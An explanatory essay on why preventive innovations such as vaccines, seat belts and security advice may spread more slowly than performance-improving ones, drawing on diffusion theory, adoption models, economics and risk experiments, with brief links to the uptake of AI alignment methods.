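# Why preventive innovations spread more slowly than performance-improving ones

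## What a preventive innovation is and what is claimed about its spread

A preventive innovation is a new product or practice that a person or organisation adopts now to lower the chance of an unwanted event later. The usual examples are vaccines, seat belts, soil conservation and contraceptives. Researchers who study diffusion, the process by which a new idea spreads through a population, have held for more than forty years that preventive innovations spread unusually slowly. They attribute this to a reward that comes late, if at all, and is hard to see because it consists of something not happening. A performance-improving innovation, such as a higher-yielding seed or a faster machine, instead brings a gain that the adopter notices in ordinary use.

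The question has recently become relevant to AI alignment methods, which are techniques meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or to detect when it does not. Some of these methods guard against rare, severe failures that may be years away, so a developer who adopts one must put in effort now for a benefit that nobody may ever observe. If innovations do spread more slowly because they are preventive, these methods could come into common use too late to prevent such failures.

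### The Los Molinas campaign

The claim comes chiefly from Everett Rogers, an American communication scholar whose textbook, *Diffusion of Innovations*, went through five editions. Rogers (2003) begins with a public health campaign in Los Molinas, a village of two hundred families on the Peruvian coast. Every test of the village's water sources found contamination, and boiling the water would have prevented much typhoid and other disease. Fifteen women in the village already boiled their water, and a health worker named Nelida spent two years urging other housewives to do the same. She visited every home several times and a doctor gave public talks in support, but she persuaded only eleven families.

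The benefit of boiling water was hidden. One woman who refused asked how creatures too small to see or feel could hurt a grown person, and thought poverty and hunger were threats enough. But Rogers mostly blames local custom and Nelida's approach. Villagers classed foods and drinks as "hot" or "cold" by a scheme that had little to do with temperature, and by custom only the sick drank cooked water, so a healthy woman who boiled hers broke a norm. Nelida concentrated on the wrong people, including a woman the neighbours thought sickly and a highland migrant they shunned. She ignored the opinion leaders, whose example other villagers followed, and many poorer families thought she was a snooper.

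Nelida concentrated on twenty-one families, visiting each between fifteen and twenty-five times, and all eleven converts came from this group. Her persuasion therefore worked on about half of these families, but the practice never spread from them to their neighbours. Los Molinas illustrates well how diffusion can stall, but it is rather weak evidence about prevention, since a performance-improving practice that broke the same norm might have stalled too.

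### The adoption curve and the five attributes

An adopter is whoever decides to use an innovation, whether a farmer, a hospital or a government. The cumulative share of adopters, plotted against time, usually forms an S-shaped curve. The best-known example is hybrid seed corn in Iowa, which the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied in two farming communities. As Rogers retells it, only 10% of farmers had adopted the seed by 1933, after five years, but 40% had by 1936, and by 1941 all but two of the 259 farmers in the study had. The curve steepens because adopters talk to one another. Farmers typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but mostly their neighbours persuaded them to adopt it. The curve flattens again as fewer non-adopters remain.

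Some curves are steep and others gradual. Rogers explains much of the difference by five attributes of the innovation, as potential adopters perceive them and regardless of what an expert would measure:

- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than the existing practice. Pocket calculators gained a great deal of it when their price fell from about $250 in 1972 to about $10 a few years later.
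- Compatibility is how well the innovation fits the adopters' values, experience and needs. Boiled water in Los Molinas fitted badly.
- Complexity is how hard the innovation seems to understand or use. Nelida's case for boiling rested on germ theory, which the villagers did not follow.
- Trialability is how easily someone can try the innovation on a small scale before commitment. Iowa farmers usually planted about an acre of hybrid corn first.
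- Observability is how easily others can see the results. Solar water heaters in California tend to cluster, three or four to a block.

Complexity should slow adoption and the other four should speed it. Rogers gives most weight to relative advantage and compatibility.

### How Rogers stated the claim

Rogers (1983), in the third edition of the textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*, defines a preventive innovation as a new idea that an individual adopts to avoid a possible unwanted future event. His examples are insurance, seat belts, soil conservation, inoculation and contraception. He says such innovations have "an especially low rate of adoption", partly because their reward is not immediate. He treats the immediacy of the reward as one part of relative advantage, and argues that promoters struggle to demonstrate the advantage of a preventive innovation because it comes at an unknown time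 in the future. In a footnote, he adds that low observability also slows adoption.

In his 1987 chapter on the subject, *The diffusion of innovations perspective*, Rogers argued that preventive behaviours are "particularly difficult to bring about". His examples included low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance. He contrasted them with the many innovations that "offer an immediate increase in some desired quantity", which are roughly the performance-improving ones. He also thought that prevention campaigns using strategies from diffusion theory had tended to do better than other preventive efforts, so he did not regard slow adoption as inevitable.

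Rogers later used milder wording in a short paper on addiction, *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002). He wrote that such innovations diffuse "rather slowly", and only "in part" because of delayed rewards. He proposed five strategies for speeding them up: changing how people perceive the innovation, above all by stressing its relative advantage; recruiting champions to promote it with their personal influence; using peer support to shift group norms; placing the message in popular entertainment; and activating the networks through which peers already talk.

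Most of this works through social influence, which Nelida's campaign lacked, and does little to make the reward come sooner. Incentives can do that. Rogers had concluded in 1983, mostly from experience with family planning, that paying adopters raises the rate of adoption. He warned that people who adopt for the payment have less reason to continue.

The definition also changed. According to Dohmen and Raman's *Healthy Food as a New Technology* (2018), the 2003 edition defines a preventive innovation as an idea that people adopt now "to lower the probability of some unwanted event later". Lowering a probability is a weaker claim than avoiding a possibility. The event may still happen, or it might never have happened anyway, and in either case adopters cannot tell from their own experience whether the innovation did anything. The newer wording also fits insurance badly, because a flood policy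 lowers the chance that a flood ruins the policyholder but not the chance of a flood.

Other researchers have since applied the label to very different things. Bertrand (2004), in *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS*, applies it to measures that halt HIV transmission. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, apply it to solar power in Finland. They usefully treat prevention as one quality an innovation may have among others, rather than sorting innovations into preventive and non-preventive ones. Solar panels, for example, may help limit climate change and also cut electricity bills. Similarly, an alignment method may guard against a disaster and also make an AI product more pleasant to use.

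Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen expected the preventive quality to put people off. Instead, in their survey of 284 visitors to an electricity company's website, it contributed more than any other factor to the stated intention to adopt. This result fits poorly with the usual view, but it is limited evidence. The respondents chose to take part and reported only intentions. A survey about one product can also show why some people want it more than others do, but not whether it spreads more slowly than a different product.

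### Three meanings of "slower"

"Slower" can mean that people start using an innovation later, that its use then grows more gradually, or that its use levels off at a lower share of the population. A remedy for one of these may not help with the others. In the 1950s, the economist Zvi Griliches described the spread of hybrid corn across American regions by the same three features of the adoption curve: its date of origin, slope and ceiling.

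A standard equation for S-shaped growth, the logistic, makes the difference exact. In the form that Dohmen and Raman use,

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

where P is the share of people who have adopted at time t, r is the intrinsic rate of adoption and K is the ceiling, the largest share that will ever adopt. When P is small the bracket is close to 1 and adoption grows almost exponentially at rate r. As P approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, so an innovation with r = 0.8 needs five and a half years and one with r = 0.4 needs eleven. Changing K does not alter that time at all. The wait before first use is a third quantity, which shifts the whole curve to the right and leaves its shape alone.

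Rogers usually measures the rate of adoption by how long a population takes to reach a given percentage of users. If that time is counted from when the innovation becomes available, it is an adoption lag, which combines all three quantities. An innovation that 40% of people use after ten years may still be spreading slowly toward 80%, or it may have stopped spreading for good.

A single figure for seat belt use can easily mislead, because use can keep rising even when non-users seem settled in their refusal. Rogers's 2003 edition reports that 73% of Americans wore seat belts in 2002. Non-users told researchers that the effort outweighed the possible benefit and that their own chance of an accident was negligible. By 2017, according to figures that Dohmen and Raman cite, use had reached 90.1% in the high-income group and 86.7% in the low-income group.

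Dohmen and Raman expect a preventive innovation to have a lower ceiling on adoption, and their model of healthy eating depends heavily on that expectation. Between 2003–04 and 2011–12, the share of high-income Americans with at least a middling diet rose from 48.5% to 62.5%, while the low-income share rose from 31.9% to 38.4%. The model takes its ceilings from the seat-belt figures and then finds the rates of climb that match the dietary data. On those assumptions, and with healthy food becoming steadily cheaper relative to unhealthy food, nearly 90% of the richer group and slightly over 70% of the poorer group would eat this way after four decades. But eight years of data from the middle of a curve are weak evidence of where it will end, and a lower ceiling with a faster climb might have matched the same years about as well.

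### How rarely anyone has compared innovations directly

To test the claim, a researcher would compare how quickly preventive and performance-improving innovations spread through the same population. Very little diffusion research makes this kind of comparison. *Introduction of safety and quality standards for private health care providers* (Rakic, Novakovic and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a table in which Rogers sorted the field's findings by type. About 58% of the findings concern innovativeness, meaning who adopts early and who adopts late, and 1% compare how quickly different innovations spread in one social system.

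That 1% is a share of generalisations, though people often take it for a share of publications. Rogers explains in the 1983 edition that he counted 6,811 generalisations in the 1,084 empirical reports available in 1968, so 1% is about seventy of them, on innovations of every kind. The count is old, but Rogers's impression in 1983 was that the proportions had hardly changed.

The few studies of this type show what a proper test might look like. Fliegel and Kivlin, whose work Rogers summarises, asked 229 Pennsylvania dairy farmers about thirty-three dairy innovations and fifteen attributes of each. The innovations that farmers saw as most rewarding and least risky spread fastest. Observability and trialability mattered less, which is a mild reason not to rely too heavily on the invisibility of prevention to explain slow adoption. A researcher could add a rating of how preventive each innovation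 is and test whether that rating still predicts slow adoption after controlling for cost, profit and fit with local values.

Another difficulty is that, as Rogers concedes, most researchers asked about an innovation's attributes after people had adopted or rejected it. A farmer who has used a new seed for years may well rate it as advantageous because he uses it.

Without such comparisons, the familiar examples are hard to interpret. Rogers cites soil conservation as a preventive innovation that spread slowly, but a few pages later he attributes its slow spread to a conflict with the value American farmers place on production. Contraception meets religious objections in some countries. It also spreads at very different speeds in places where its preventive character is the same. Rogers reports that in two Korean villages that had received the same national programme, 57% of eligible couples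 in one had adopted family planning, compared with 26% in the other. He attributes the difference to the villages' leaders and networks.

Performance-improving innovations vary just as widely in how quickly people adopt them. Iowa farmers took an average of nine years to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it and about two years to adopt a new weed spray, even though both could show results within a season. Because adoption times differ so much within one class, a single slow case is weak evidence that preventive innovations spread more slowly, even a case as striking as the British navy's long delay in adopting citrus juice against scurvy.

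Researchers also sometimes apply the label circularly. Rakic and colleagues studied safety standards for health care providers in the Republic of Srpska, part of Bosnia and Herzegovina. They call the standards a preventive innovation partly because providers adopted them slowly. If slow uptake helps decide what counts as preventive, then preventive innovations spread slowly partly by definition. Their account also includes a simpler reason for the delay. The standards became mandatory in 2012, but the law set no clear deadline, and providers who ignored them faced no real penalties.

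## Theory: how an averted harm weakens the forces that spread an innovation

The claim that prevention slows adoption mixes several causes together, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. The delayed reward that Rogers stressed is one of at least five:

- The reward may come late, while the adopter pays now. If delay were the main obstacle, promoters could speed adoption by adding a small gift at the moment of adoption, or by letting people pay later. More proof that the measure works would change little.
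- The reward is uncertain. The harm may never come, and the measure may fail to stop it. Better evidence would settle doubts about whether the measure works. Doubts about whether the harm will come are harder to remove, but an insurer can get round them by cutting the premium of everyone who adopts, which replaces an unlikely large saving with a certain small one.
- The reward is invisible. Nobody can point to the accident that did not happen, so adopters and their neighbours have little to learn from. Published comparisons of large groups would help. So would a proxy measure, which is something measurable now, such as blood pressure, that stands in for a rare or later harm.
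- The harm may fall on other people. Economists call a cost or benefit of this kind an externality. If a factory owner fits a filter to a chimney, the owner pays and the people downwind breathe more easily. Liability, a subsidy or a mandate (a legal or contractual rule that requires adoption) would speed adoption. Convincing the owner that the filter works would not.
- The measure may be unpleasant or costly to use. A cheaper or more comfortable version would then spread faster. This obstacle has nothing to do with prevention as such, since a tractor with a painful seat would sell badly too.

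Flu vaccination involves all five causes. The injection hurts today, the flu may arrive months later or never, nobody can identify the infection the vaccine stopped, and some of the benefit goes to people the vaccinated person would have infected. We can therefore learn very little from low uptake of flu vaccine about which cause matters most.

### The adopter's calculation

Most of these causes have a place in a simple sum. For someone deciding whether to adopt,

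expected gain = (yearly chance of harm) × (share of the risk removed) × (loss the adopter bears) × (discount for delay)

The adopter compares this gain with the money, effort and discomfort the measure requires each year. Suppose the harm strikes one person in 1,000 each year and causes a $4,000 loss, the measure halves the risk, and there is no delay to discount. The expected gain is $2 a year, so the measure is worth having if the money, effort and discomfort together amount to $1 a year.

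If the adopter bears only a quarter of the loss, because an insurer, an employer or a stranger bears the rest, the adopter's gain falls to 50 cents. The measure is then no longer worth $1 to the adopter, although it still saves $2 a year for everyone combined. Since the terms multiply, improving one may not be enough. Even a perfect version of this measure, which removed the whole risk, would raise the adopter's gain only to $1.

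Delay also reduces the present value of a preventive benefit. A childhood vaccination, for example, may protect against a disease of middle age. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $2 gain is worth about $1 today if it arrives in fourteen years and 75 cents if it arrives in twenty.

That kind of discounting treats each year of waiting alike, but people also tend to give extra weight to whatever happens right now, which economists call present bias. They usually model it by multiplying every future payoff, near or far, by an additional factor below 1. With a factor of 0.4, which is rather extreme but keeps the numbers simple, a $2 gain next month counts as 80 cents, so a person will not pay $1 for it today. If asked about adopting next month instead, the same person sincerely agrees, because the cost and the gain both lie in the future and shrink by the same factor, so the gain still looks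 twice as large as the cost. When next month comes, the cost is immediate again, and the person puts off adopting.

Present bias can therefore lead people to spend years intending to adopt an innovation without ever doing so. Surveys of stated intentions, such as the Finnish one about solar power, would count them as willing adopters.

The formula also leaves out people's attitudes to risk. Many people will pay more than their expected loss for full insurance, but they may not do the same for a measure that only reduces a risk. If a measure halves a risk, there is still a small chance that the adopter pays for it and then suffers the harm anyway. That is the worst outcome, and a very cautious person may dislike the chance of it. Similarly, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) found that people strongly resist an insurance policy with a small chance of not paying out.

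If a million people adopt the $1 measure, it averts 500 harms a year and saves $2 million, but each adopter comes out only $1 ahead on average. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the prevention paradox. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), he wrote that a measure can do a great deal for the population while it "offers little to each participating individual". Doctors express the same idea as the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a measure for one of them to benefit. Here, 2,000 people must use the measure for a year to avert one harm. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains that this number rises as the outcome becomes rarer, which makes it attractive to concentrate on people at high risk.

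Concentrating on high-risk people can leave most of the harm in place. Suppose 10,000 people face a yearly risk of 1 in 100, another 990,000 face 1 in 1,000, and the preventive measure costs $5. The measure is worth $20 to each person in the high-risk group, so they adopt it. It is worth only $2 to each of the others, so they refuse. Adoption levels off at 1% of the population, although no one has made a mistake. The people who refused suffer 990 harms a year, compared with 50 among the adopters.

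In this example, the costs and gains limit how many people eventually adopt the innovation. The speed of adoption depends more on how people learn about those costs and gains, and on whether they copy one another. The invisibility of an averted harm affects that speed, though the formula has no term for it.

### Why experience teaches little

A farmer who plants an acre of hybrid corn beside the old variety can compare the two at harvest, but someone who adopts a preventive measure gets no comparison that clear. The formulas statisticians use to plan trials show how large this difference in clarity is.

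Suppose a measure really does cut a yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and a researcher wants to detect this by comparing adopters with non-adopters for a year. Each group must contain about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, which is the significance level. The 0.84 gives the researcher an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is the power of the trial. The answer is about 47,000 adopter-years, and as many years of non-adopters. In a typical trial of that size some 47 non-adopters and 24 adopters would suffer the harm, and the whole conclusion would depend on the gap between those two small numbers.

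For a performance-improving innovation, such as higher-yielding seed, the formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the gain in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary from one adopter to the next. A gain of half a standard deviation takes about 63 adopters per group.

Farmers do not wait for statistical significance, and a person who accepts weaker evidence can compare smaller groups. But a laxer standard replaces (1.96 + 0.84)² with the same smaller number in both formulas, so both groups shrink in the same proportion and the preventive comparison still requires about 750 times as many people. If the harm were ten times rarer, it would require about 7,500 times as many.

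One person's experience is almost useless by comparison. Of every hundred people who use this measure for forty years, about ninety-six would have escaped the harm without it. The measure saves about two, who cannot know that it did. The other two suffer the harm anyway and may well conclude the measure does not work. Non-adopters avoid the cost every year and nearly all of them come to no harm, so their experience seems to confirm that they chose well.

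Adopters can get round this by relying on someone else's large study, but only if the harm has happened often enough to study. If a disaster has not happened in a hundred years, its yearly chance could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), and nobody can tell from the record whether a precaution lowered that chance. Some of the AI failures that alignment methods target have never happened. For such harms, adopters have to rely on theory or a proxy measure, and they need some reason to believe that the proxy tracks the harm.

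### Imitation and the Bass model

Most people do not learn from their own trials. They copy others, as the Iowa farmers did, and a model from marketing shows how much this can matter. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, made the timing of a person's first purchase depend on how many people had already bought. The model gave good predictions of when sales of eleven consumer durables would peak. Its equation is

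f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

where F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which new ones are adopting. The left side is therefore the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so. It has two parts. The coefficient of innovation, p, stands for influences that do not depend on earlier adopters, such as advertising or an official campaign. The coefficient of imitation, q, stands for the influence of people who have adopted already, so its effect grows as they become more numerous. Marketing texts such as *The Bass Model* also use the names external and internal influence.

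Solving the equation for the time at which half the eventual adopters have adopted gives

half-adoption time = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, half of eventual adopters have adopted after about 8 years. If q falls to 0.1 and p stays the same, this takes about 23 years. The two curves start almost identically, because in the first year there is hardly anyone to imitate, and then they separate. After ten years, 76% of eventual adopters have adopted in the first case and 15% in the second.

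Promotion cannot easily make up for the lower q. With q at 0.1, outside influence (p) would have to rise more than sixfold, from 0.01 to about 0.064, to bring half-adoption back to about 8 years. If q stays at 0.5, halving p delays half-adoption by less than a year and a half. A campaign that reaches people one at a time, like Nelida's in Los Molinas, therefore compensates poorly when neighbours do not influence one another.

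A value of 0.5 is ordinary for q, since average estimates run from 0.38 to 0.53 according to *Product Adoption and Diffusion*. The drop to 0.1 is only an illustration, and invisibility may not always cut imitation so sharply, because people can copy what others do without seeing what it achieves. For example, they can see a cyclist's helmet but not the injury it prevents, whereas they see neither the boiling of water in someone else's home nor its benefit. If this is right, preventive innovations that people use in public should spread faster than those they use in private, and making the use visible would help even where the result stays hidden.

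The model also doesn't explain the ceiling, since F includes only people who eventually adopt. A good fit doesn't prove that people imitated one another, either. Skinner and Staiger (2005), in *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers*, recount a long debate over tetracycline, an antibiotic that nearly 90% of physicians in several American communities were using within 17 months. Physicians who had more contact with colleagues adopted it earlier, which looked like contagion. A later reanalysis found that this effect disappeared after accounting for advertising in medical journals. But its measure of advertising was the same for every physician, so advertising could hardly explain why some adopted before others.

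### The economists' account

Economists have mostly explained the speed of adoption by profit, without giving prevention a separate role. In the classic study, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) tried to explain why adoption curves differed among American states and smaller crop districts.

The main result summarised in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) is that farmers adopted hybrid corn fastest where they stood to gain most. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the old varieties almost everywhere. A 20% increase adds ten bushels to an acre that yields fifty but only four to an acre that yields twenty, so farmers on good land gained more from switching, and they switched faster. Average corn acreage per farm, which multiplies the gain per acre, explained much of the remaining variation in adoption speed.

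Profit also explained where adoption levelled off. By 1959 nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share had settled between 30 and 60%, because hybrid seed did not pay there except on better or irrigated land. Adoption figures alone could therefore wrongly suggest that these farmers were slow to adopt.

Southern farmers also seemed slow to adopt hybrid corn because good hybrids for southern conditions began to appear only in the mid-1940s, more than a decade after the Corn Belt had them. Seed producers had gone first to the regions where they expected the largest profits. The same thing could easily happen to a preventive innovation. If buyers will pay little for it, few firms will adapt it to local needs or advertise it, and its late start may then look like resistance from buyers.

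Griliches gave two reasons why profit should affect the speed of adoption as well as its ceiling. People react faster to a larger stimulus, and they need less time to discover a large difference. He compared the farmer to a statistician who keeps sampling only until the answer is clear. Such an experiment ends sooner when the gap between the two options is large, and later when the results vary a lot. The same logic underlies the 47,000 adopter-years, so the economists' account already contains a version of the invisibility problem. On this view, a preventive measure with an excellent average return could still spread slowly, because its return varies from nothing for almost everyone to an enormous amount for a few.

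Industrial innovations seem to follow a similar pattern. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that profitability, the size of the required investment, and features of the industry such as the number and size of its firms explained much of why some techniques spread faster than others. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, he reports that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railroads and brewing to begin using the important new techniques he sampled, which included the continuous mining machine and the continuous wide strip mill for steel. These innovations improved performance, and their buyers were large companies with good reason to want them.

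Mansfield's work also shows that innovations other than preventive ones have externalities. He and his colleagues estimated the returns on 17 industrial innovations and found a median return of 56% a year to society and 25% to the firm that developed the innovation. The gap is between the returns to society and to developers, not adopters, but it means that many ordinary innovations benefit people who did not pay for them.

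### When refusal is sensible

Economists argue that people may be slow to adopt a preventive measure because it isn't worth adopting. Herley (2009) made the most thorough version of this argument, about computer security, in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that users were right to choose weak passwords and ignore warnings, habits that experts had long complained about.

In the simplest example from Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Any advice that takes longer than a second a day to follow therefore takes users more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Herley thought that much real advice failed this test and would have done more damage than the attacks if people had not ignored it.

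He then challenged the other terms of the sum. Some advice removed very little of the risk. A strong password, for example, does not protect against software that records keystrokes or a fake site that tricks the user into typing the password. Users also bore little of the loss, because American rules capped their liability for unauthorised transfers at $50 if they reported the loss within two days, and several banks promised to refund everything. Following the advice, however, took a lot of effort. The average user had about 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so never reusing a password would have meant remembering nearly four times as many.

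Herley also worked out the most time per year that users of the payment firm PayPal could justify spending on security advice. PayPal had fraud losses of about $8.8 million a year and 70 million active users, which is less than 13 cents per user. At the minimum wage, that equals about one minute of a user's time per year for all security advice combined.

Because banks refund stolen money, a user may sensibly refuse a precaution that is well worth taking for the user and the bank combined. As in the quarter-of-the-loss case, the remedy would be to shift the loss or the reward. Herley's calculations for time and for PayPal support a different claim, that the advice costs more than it saves even when all losses are counted, whoever bears them. If that is correct, nobody should want people to adopt the advice faster.

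The figures are the weakest part of the argument. Herley complained that data on the frequency and severity of attacks were scarce. He also used losses from a time when banks and many users were already taking precautions. If everyone stopped taking them, attacks would presumably become more profitable and more common, so these losses understate the combined value of the precautions. The argument is therefore stronger against one additional piece of advice than against security advice as a whole.

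People can be right to refuse advice without having a good reason for refusing it. Herley described users as implicitly weighing burdens against benefits, but a careful user would ignore bad advice, and so would a lazy user who ignores good advice too.

### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Griliches predicted that wherever farmers seemed to have passed up a profitable change, a closer look would show it had been less profitable than it appeared. This prediction is worth checking, but without an independent estimate of the profit, anyone could explain any slow adoption afterwards by saying the profit was low.

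With such an estimate, researchers could test directly whether preventive innovations still spread more slowly than performance-improving ones that offer adopters the same net return, a comparison the field lacks. The estimate has to count only what the adopter gains and come from large trials or records, since the invisibility of an averted harm may distort adopters' own opinions of the return.

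Another approach is to change one feature of the choice and measure how adoption responds. If people refuse because the measure is a bad deal, a dollar off the price should matter about as much as a dollar of extra benefit, whenever the benefit arrives. If present bias is the cause, a small reward today should raise adoption far more than a larger one next year. If the obstacle is that the averted harm is invisible, accurate information should speed up adoption of a good measure, but it should have little effect on people who had already judged the measure correctly and found it not worthwhile. If people refuse because others bear the harm, making the adopter liable for it should increase adoption. Experiments with prices and payments offer the most direct evidence of this kind.

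On the profit account, the people with most to gain should adopt first, which for a preventive measure usually means those at highest risk. Rogers and other sociologists expected the first adopters to be people with the right contacts and habits. The two sides argued over this in the early 1960s. As Skinner and Staiger recount, the sociologists' better evidence concerned hybrid sorghum, which farmers tended to adopt if they had already adopted hybrid corn, and less so where it was most profitable. Griliches eventually conceded that if one allowed for differences in information and attitudes to risk, the profit account could come as close to the sociological one as anybody liked, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

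Beta blockers, which reduce the demands on a weakened heart, provide a better test because large trials had measured their value. They cut deaths after a heart attack by 25% or more and cost about 20 cents a dose. Researchers had declared the benefit proven by 1985, but fifteen years later only 69% of suitable patients in the median American state received the drugs. This slow uptake can hardly be described as a sensible refusal of a poor treatment.

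Weak incentives could still help explain the slow spread of beta blockers, since the patient bears the loss while a doctor who forgets the prescription faces no obvious penalty, as Skinner and Staiger point out. But incentives were about equally weak everywhere, so they don't explain why some states did much better than others. The states that adopted beta blockers quickly were largely the ones that had adopted hybrid corn and tractors quickly decades earlier. Good corn land cannot explain why their hospitals were quicker to prescribe a heart drug. These states had better-educated populations and more social capital, meaning community ties and participation. Neither income per head nor spending on heart attack patients predicted adoption. These are only correlations among states, and the education result is puzzling, since doctors have much the same training wherever they practise.

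Skinner and Staiger (2015), in *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care*, examined whether slow adoption by hospitals reduced patients' survival. They used records of 2.8 million heart attack patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, from 1986 to 2004. Survival was substantially better at hospitals that quickly adopted beta blockers, aspirin and reperfusion, which restores blood flow to the heart. It also improved three times as much at hospitals that sped up their adoption as at those that fell back. Hospitals that adopt cheap drugs quickly are probably well run in other ways, so the drugs may not explain the whole difference. But the much worse survival at slow hospitals suggests that they were not simply declining treatments that did not suit their patients.

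This evidence strongly suggests that people sometimes adopt innovations more slowly than they should. It is much weaker evidence that prevention is the reason, because the states that were slow to adopt beta blockers had also been slow to adopt hybrid corn and tractors.

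## Surveys and laboratory experiments on how people treat rare harms

Some states and hospitals are slow to adopt almost anything, so comparing places is a poor way to tell whether an innovation spread slowly because it was preventive. Surveys can instead measure what individual adopters believe about an innovation, and experimenters can change one feature of a choice while keeping the rest the same.

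### Surveys of intention

Survey researchers usually ask people how they see an innovation and whether they intend to adopt it, then correlate the answers. *Predictors of the Intent to Adopt Preventive Innovations* (Overstreet, Cegielski and Hall, 2013) pooled surveys of this kind. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior* (Weigel, Hazen and colleagues, 2014) is a similar review of information systems, which people mostly adopt to get work done. Across its 58 articles, the tendency to adopt correlated at 0.43 with compatibility, 0.42 with relative advantage, 0.38 with observability, 0.32 with trialability and −0.28 with complexity.

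Like the Finnish survey about solar power, these studies compare people rather than innovations, so they can miss the obstacle Rogers had in mind. If everyone agrees that a flood barrier's results are invisible, observability cannot correlate with intention to adopt one, even though the lack of it may discourage everyone.

In the Finnish survey, Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen asked about two schemes with no upfront cost. Customers could rent a panel in a solar park, which earned them a credit of about €1 a month, or sign a contract for solar electricity with a basic fee of about €4 a month plus a charge for the power they used.

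Contrary to the prediction, people who believed more strongly in the preventive quality had stronger intentions. With the other beliefs held constant, a belief one standard deviation stronger went with intentions 0.217 standard deviations stronger. For relative advantage, the figure was 0.177. The difference is only 0.04, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.07 or 0.08, so the survey gives little reason to think that prevention mattered more than relative advantage.

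Observability had a coefficient of 0.047, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Visibility may still matter, since observability alone correlated with intention at 0.34, not far below the 0.40 for prevention. Its coefficient shrank because people who found the results easy to see also tended to see a large relative advantage, which made the effects of the two beliefs hard to separate. The two beliefs overlapped too much to count as distinct by one standard check, but they passed another.

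Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen suggest that the benefit felt immediate because customers knew they would start using renewable electricity as soon as they signed up. They also cite Finns' knowledge of climate change and social pressure to live sustainably. If the benefit did feel immediate, the schemes lacked the delay that is supposed to make prevention hard to sell.

Another, simpler explanation is that people are keener on a product they think works. The questions about prevention were about whether solar power cuts emissions and limits climate change. The answers can hardly reflect self-interest, since one household's panel has almost no effect on the climate.

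The sample is another reason for caution. It included nobody over 65, an age group that makes up 23% of Finns, and people under 25 were about twice as common in the sample as in the population.

The result was also less consistent across related studies. *Exploring the Preventive Quality of Innovations in Adoption and Adoption Intention* (Kuperstein Blasco, 2023) includes another survey, about buying solar panels outright. Four beliefs about attributes of the kind Rogers listed predicted when people intended to buy, but answers to the questions about prevention did not. Buying panels costs far more at the start than renting one, so prevention may sway people mainly when it is cheap, though the surveys also differed in other ways. In interviews about wooden school buildings, builders and officials were more inclined to choose wood when they thought the harm it might prevent was likely and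 severe. They did not mind that the benefits lay in the future, and often cited those benefits to argue for a larger budget.

Intentions are an imperfect guide to behaviour. McDermott (2016) gives an average correlation of 0.53 between the two, which means that intentions account for 28% of the variation in what people do. Even this may overstate their influence, because people who already do something tend to say they intend to do it. Webb and Sheeran (2006) avoided this problem by pooling 47 experiments in which researchers had successfully changed people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36. A campaign that makes people much keener to take a precaution should therefore produce a smaller change in how many take it.

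Health researchers have also studied which beliefs correlate with people's actual behaviour. Sentience Institute, a research organisation, describes a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which perceived barriers, such as cost and inconvenience, were the best predictor, with a correlation of magnitude 0.30. How susceptible people felt to the harm had a correlation near zero. This suggests that unpleasantness and cost may matter more than doubts about the danger. But people who habitually take a precaution may feel safe because they take it, which would hide the effect of feeling at risk. This is less of a problem in studies of vaccination, which is usually a single decision. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) pooled 34 such studies and found that people who thought the disease more likely were more often vaccinated, with a correlation of 0.26.

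### Learning about rare losses by trying

Psychologists call a choice a "decision from description" when people read the odds and a "decision from experience" when they learn them by trying. A patient who reads the leaflet in a packet of pills decides from description. Someone who has never lost a file and wonders whether to back up a hard drive decides mostly from experience.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared choices based on descriptions with choices based on experience. One group read a description of two options, such as a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The other group saw only two unlabelled buttons. Each click on a button showed one outcome drawn from that option, and people could click as often as they liked before making the one choice that counted.

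| The gamble and the certain alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or win 3 | 36% | 88% |

Choosing between a certain loss of 3 points and a risk of losing 32 closely resembles deciding whether to take a precaution. The certain loss is the price of the precaution, and the gamble is going without it. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the precaution is slightly the better choice. Of the people who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled the outcomes.

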